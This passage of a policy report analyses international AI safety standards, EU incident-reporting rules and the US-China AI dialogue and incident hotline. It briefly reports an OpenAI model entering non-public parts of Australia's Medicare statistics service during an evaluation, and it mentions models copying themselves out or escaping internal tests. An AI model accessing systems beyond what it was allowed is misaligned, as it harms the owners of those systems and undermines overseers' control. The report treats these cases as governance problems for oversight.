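The way Washington did it is more worrying for them. The ban covered every foreign national, so it treated a British official the same as a Chinese one. It was also in force throughout the G7 summit of 15 to 17 June, where leaders discussed the "trusted partners" scheme. They could see that being a trusted partner might not protect a hospital or bank that had built its systems on Claude. Soon afterwards OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to partners approved by the US government, according to SiliconANGLE, so access to the next models would also depend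 on Washington.

The order also created a problem for safety testing because, read literally, it barred the staff of every foreign safety institute from using the models it covered. If the United States repeated the order under OpenAI's plan, ten of the eleven countries writing the standard could lose access to the models they were supposed to measure, just when one of those models was suspected of having a flaw.

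The November chip rule put Singapore in a similarly awkward position. OpenAI wants Singapore's institute to help write the standard, while the Commerce Department lists the country as a high risk for diverting chips to China. Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). The US government says it may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. Brazil and Indonesia, which are also on the list, have already signed up to China's new organisation.

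### Europe already has rules

The European Union needs an American-led standard less than most governments do, because it has its own binding rules. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

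A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It includes loss of control among the risks they must assess, and tells them to consider whether a model can automate AI research. It also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents:

- Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out.
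- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

European governments would probably worry that companies would use a weaker international standard to attack Europe's rules. If the standard gave developers fifteen days to report any incident, as California does, companies could call Europe's two-day deadline an obstacle to trade. Trump has already threatened tariffs over digital rules he dislikes. The standard might also define frontier models differently, since OpenAI would identify them by their capabilities and European law starts with compute. The European Commission can also designate a model on the basis of its capabilities, however, which makes this less of a problem.

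Some allied governments also want to lead. In September, Devdiscourse reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told the UN that his country was ready to lead a global push on AI standards. He evidently supported setting standards but didn't think the United States had to lead the effort.

### Taking rules that others wrote

Most countries have no frontier developer, so a standard that covers only frontier models would require nothing of their companies. These countries could still object to being bound by it, because they would use the models while others decided which risks to test for and which incidents to count.

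If a severity scale ranked incidents by financial loss, an AI attack that shut down a Kenyan hospital might score lower than one that briefly disrupted an American bank. Testers who worked only in English could also miss that a model gives dangerous help when asked in Swahili. These choices look technical, and a committee of countries with large AI industries could make them without realizing that anyone would disagree.

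Kenya would have a vote in OpenAI's process if the process includes voting, but it is the only African country on the list, and there are none from Latin America or the Middle East. Fu told the Security Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and asked for developing countries to have a greater say. This position helps China diplomatically, although China is not a typical developing country in AI. Smaller states have not simply adopted China's position. Many of the governments behind the declaration that Finland and Norway launched in September have no frontier laboratory, and they asked for mandatory testing, so they may resist OpenAI's standard mainly because it is too weak.

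### Any standard, or only an American one?

Some of these objections would remain even if the same text came from an open process that the United States could neither control nor block.

| Objection | Who raises it, or probably would | Against what? |
|---|---|---|
| A small group writes the rules | China, countries without frontier laboratories | American leadership, or any closed club |
| The standard preserves the American lead | Chinese commentators and scholars | Mostly American leadership |
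| Washington can cut off access | Allies and other users | American leadership |
| Cooperation is one-sided while chip controls tighten | China, perhaps Southeast Asian countries | American leadership |
| A weak standard undermines stricter laws | The EU | Any weak standard |
| Inspectors could steal secrets | China and the United States | Any standard with inspections |
| Open-weight developers cannot comply | Chinese developers | Any standard with monitoring after release |
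| Each state should set its own controls | Russia, and often the United States | Any binding standard |

The institutes could answer the complaint that the group is closed by opening the membership and approving each text by a two-thirds vote, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. The United States might dislike being outvoted on how to measure American laboratories, but under OpenAI's plan each government decides whether to adopt the result, so the vote would not bind any of them. The institutes could also state in the text that it is a minimum and that countries may go further, which would meet much of Europe's concern.

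The United States could promise in advance that approved testers at partner institutes will keep their access to a model even if it suspends access for everyone else. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could make that promise alone, because an export order overrides a company's contracts. The risk would be small, since a few dozen vetted testers are unlikely to misuse a flawed model, and they might help fix it.

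Chip export controls are a harder obstacle, because a Chinese company that reported honestly could expose its suppliers. Governments could agree not to use information gathered under the standard to enforce export rules, but the United States would then give up valuable evidence about smuggling, and many members of Congress would call the agreement an amnesty. The first version of the standard could avoid the problem by leaving out chips, since neither an incident scale nor a measure of AI-led research requires knowing where a laboratory got its hardware.

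None of this would persuade Washington to lift the controls, and Beijing might refuse to join for that reason alone. The institutes should therefore publish their methods in full and let anyone use them. A Chinese laboratory could then measure its automated research the same way an American one does, without its government joining anything led by the United States.

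## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at each of their three meetings between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue and to open an incident channel, a line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. Laboratories can share a measuring method without their governments, but only governments can agree to exchange such warnings or to halt research together. The two governments' published accounts of the meetings nearly match for the September summit but differ a good deal for the other two.

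### Beijing in May

The two governments had held talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the discussion drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two sides also had different aims, as China seemed to treat the dialogue partly as a way to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while American officials saw it as specialised risk management.

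After Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026, the two governments both confirmed only that they would hold talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would also "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to the talks, but he did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, which lists the summit's results, does not mention AI.

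### The September talks

Trade negotiators then took over the AI talks. Scholars at Fudan University think this was practical because the trade teams already meet often and have a stable channel. They also expected the talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

Reuters reported on 4 September that planned AI talks between the two countries would be the first formal ones of Trump's second term. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, held trade consultations in the United States the weekend before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry confirmed afterwards that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but the ministry did not describe what they discussed.

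Bessent focused on creating the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

### Washington

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, and Trump stressed the importance of keeping up a dialogue.

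This time the official accounts agree on the substance. The White House announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both in seventh place and adds that the two militaries will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

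The governments used different names for the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's list says "AI" throughout, though *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that its foreign ministry said it "respects the U.S. formulation". The difference is harmless as long as everyone treats the terms as synonyms, but a future American official could take "super intelligence" in its usual, narrower sense and argue that a channel for "SI incidents" doesn't cover ordinary models. A Chinese official could just as reasonably think that "AI incidents" include a self-driving car crash.

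### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a broad and a narrow version of the agreement. The broad version is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the narrow one is that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picked its own target in a small skirmish would violate the broad version but perhaps not the narrow one.

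The official Chinese account of the meeting, by Xinhua, mentions neither the guardrails nor military AI. It says Xi called for AI to stay under human control, which is consistent with both but doesn't commit China to either. The evidence for the guardrails is therefore little more than a remark in a television interview. The military understanding is more credible, because it extends a 2024 declaration by Xi and Joe Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

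It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. China counts the session at the trade talks as the first, and both governments promised another for November. On 8 October China's foreign ministry would not say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). By 17 November the governments had still not announced a date. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so they may be counting the leaders' conversation there as the promised session. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

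### How would the incident channel work?

A real case shows what the channel would have to handle. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed records tied to individual patients. If the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, the channel might work like this:

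1. OpenAI notices the intrusion and tells the US government.
2. An American official decides that it is serious enough for a warning.
3. The official tells Beijing which system the model entered and what it did there.
4. A Chinese official confirms receipt, warns whoever runs the system and asks questions.
5. The two sides keep in touch until OpenAI has stopped the model and China has checked the damage.

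The United States and China have agreed on almost none of this. Bessent said only that each side should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models.

The process could fail at the start because American developers have no legal duty to report such incidents to the federal government. A company also has to notice an incident before it can report it, and OpenAI has not always noticed promptly.

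The two governments would also have to decide which incidents require a warning. Under the American proposal, a break-in at a health statistics service might not count as a national security threat, but Chinese investigators who traced it to an American company could easily suspect espionage. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. The threshold should therefore depend partly on how an incident would look to the other government. Any unauthorised entry by a model into the other side's official systems would require a warning, even if the model did no damage.

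Neither government has said who would staff the line. The Treasury negotiated it but doesn't normally investigate break-ins by AI agents. The staff would need technical knowledge and permission to answer at once, and that permission can be hard to get in Beijing. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

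The public statements also do not specify what either side must do after an alert. China would probably ask for the model's logs to check that the intrusion was an accident, and OpenAI would not want to hand them over because they could reveal how its agents work. Both sides would have reason to be suspicious, since a government that had deliberately hacked its rival could use the channel to blame a runaway model. Bessent already says that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

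### The line between Washington and Moscow

LaRoche compares the channel to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct link. It was a pair of teleprinters, and the agreement specified the equipment and cable route. Each government kept its end staffed around the clock.

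The link proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flights for an attack.

The 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did not list events that either side had to report. In 1971, the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. The United States and China could also open a hotline first and agree on a reporting rule later, but an eight-year gap would be far too long for AI.

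The AI channel is also harder to make work than a nuclear hotline because it depends on companies to report incidents. AI incidents start inside companies, and the victim may not be able to tell whose model was responsible. The Moscow link never depended on company reporting, because governments control their own nuclear weapons and usually know when something has gone wrong with one.

### What could grow into a standard?

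Three parts of a standard for self-improving AI have at least a starting point in the talks:

| Part of a standard | What the governments have said | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing practice | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods | Chinese confirmation, and tests of models used only inside a company |
| Incident notice | Both agreed to open a channel | Staff, a definition and a duty to report |
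| Human control | Both support it in general terms | Any rule about AI research |
| Thresholds | Nothing | A shared measure of automated research |
| Verification | Nothing | Any way to check the other side's statements |
| Limits | Trump's undefined "minimum guardrails" | A level at which anyone must stop |

The United States and China have made the most progress on notifying each other of incidents. Bessent's description covers a government's "models" and does not limit them to those a company has released, so it could include research agents that escape during an internal test. The two governments could adopt a common severity scale and agree to warn each other of any incident above a certain level.

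The testing exchange would need to change more, because Bessent spoke of evaluating models before their release, not before a company uses them internally. American and Chinese officials could start by comparing how their laboratories test a model before giving it control of experiments, which would reveal less than exchanging test results.

The United States and China could keep extending the principle that humans should control AI. Their leaders began with nuclear weapons in 2024, and Bessent says they have now moved on to military decisions. They could next declare that a person must approve any AI system's successor, a rule that prominent Chinese scientists have endorsed. Such a declaration would be easy to make because it requires no inspectors, but neither country could be sure that the other was following it.

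Thresholds, verification and limits are much harder to agree on, and nothing the two governments have announced leads directly to them. To agree on a limit, officials would have to define the guardrails that Trump and Xi left vague, and then accept some way of checking each other's laboratories.

### Is a two-party deal the realistic route?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to remain a modest exchange between technical experts. They adopt an idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who recommends "parallel" action, in which each government would explain how it tests models and reduces risks, then adopt the safeguards it finds worthwhile, whether or not the other does the same. The talks would begin with a short list of technical problems, such as hacking and help with making weapons, and leave out export controls.

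Some American specialists want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two governments define red lines and set up a way to manage crises. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the two sides must rebuild some trust before they can define red lines.

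The case for a two-party route is fairly strong. Most frontier developers and their closest rivals are in these two countries, and only two governments would have to agree. The Trump administration also accepts this kind of AI diplomacy. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, says the United States is "committed to diplomacy and dialogue". Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials argue the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials have presumably noticed this too, so they may send people who say little.

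Parallel action works for safeguards that a country would want anyway. The United States benefits from testing its models even if China doesn't test its own. Before halting self-improvement, though, each country would want the other to promise to do the same, and a way to check that promise. MacCarthy and Schonander's approach could therefore build trust, but the talks would have to become a negotiation before they could produce a limit.

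The dialogue is also fragile. It grew out of the trade talks, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A new tariff dispute could end the AI talks even if the risks from AI stayed the same.

### Would it displace a wider agreement?

Other governments have some reason to worry that the talks between the United States and China would get in the way of a wider agreement. After the Washington summit, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. The United States could now answer any proposal for a wider agreement by pointing to its talks with China.

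China officially wants to address AI governance both through the UN and in talks with the United States. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough for global governance, Guo said the UN should remain the main channel and called the talks "an important pathway", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

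The divisions already existed, so it is hard to blame the dialogue for them. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine other countries signed an agreement on AI supply chains. China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small circles". But China had founded its own AI organisation that summer without the United States. If the two-party talks ended, the two governments would not necessarily put the effort into the UN instead.

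The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partly encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967, and almost every country later joined the treaty. But it kept the exemptions that suited its two drafters. A standard written by the United States and China alone might likewise be lenient on American and Chinese laboratories.

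A two-party channel also leaves out most possible victims. Australia would have learned nothing from it about the model in its Medicare system. The safety institutes could reduce this problem by publishing a severity scale before the United States and China choose one of their own. If the two governments then used that scale for their channel, an incident that warranted a warning to Beijing would also warrant one to Canberra.
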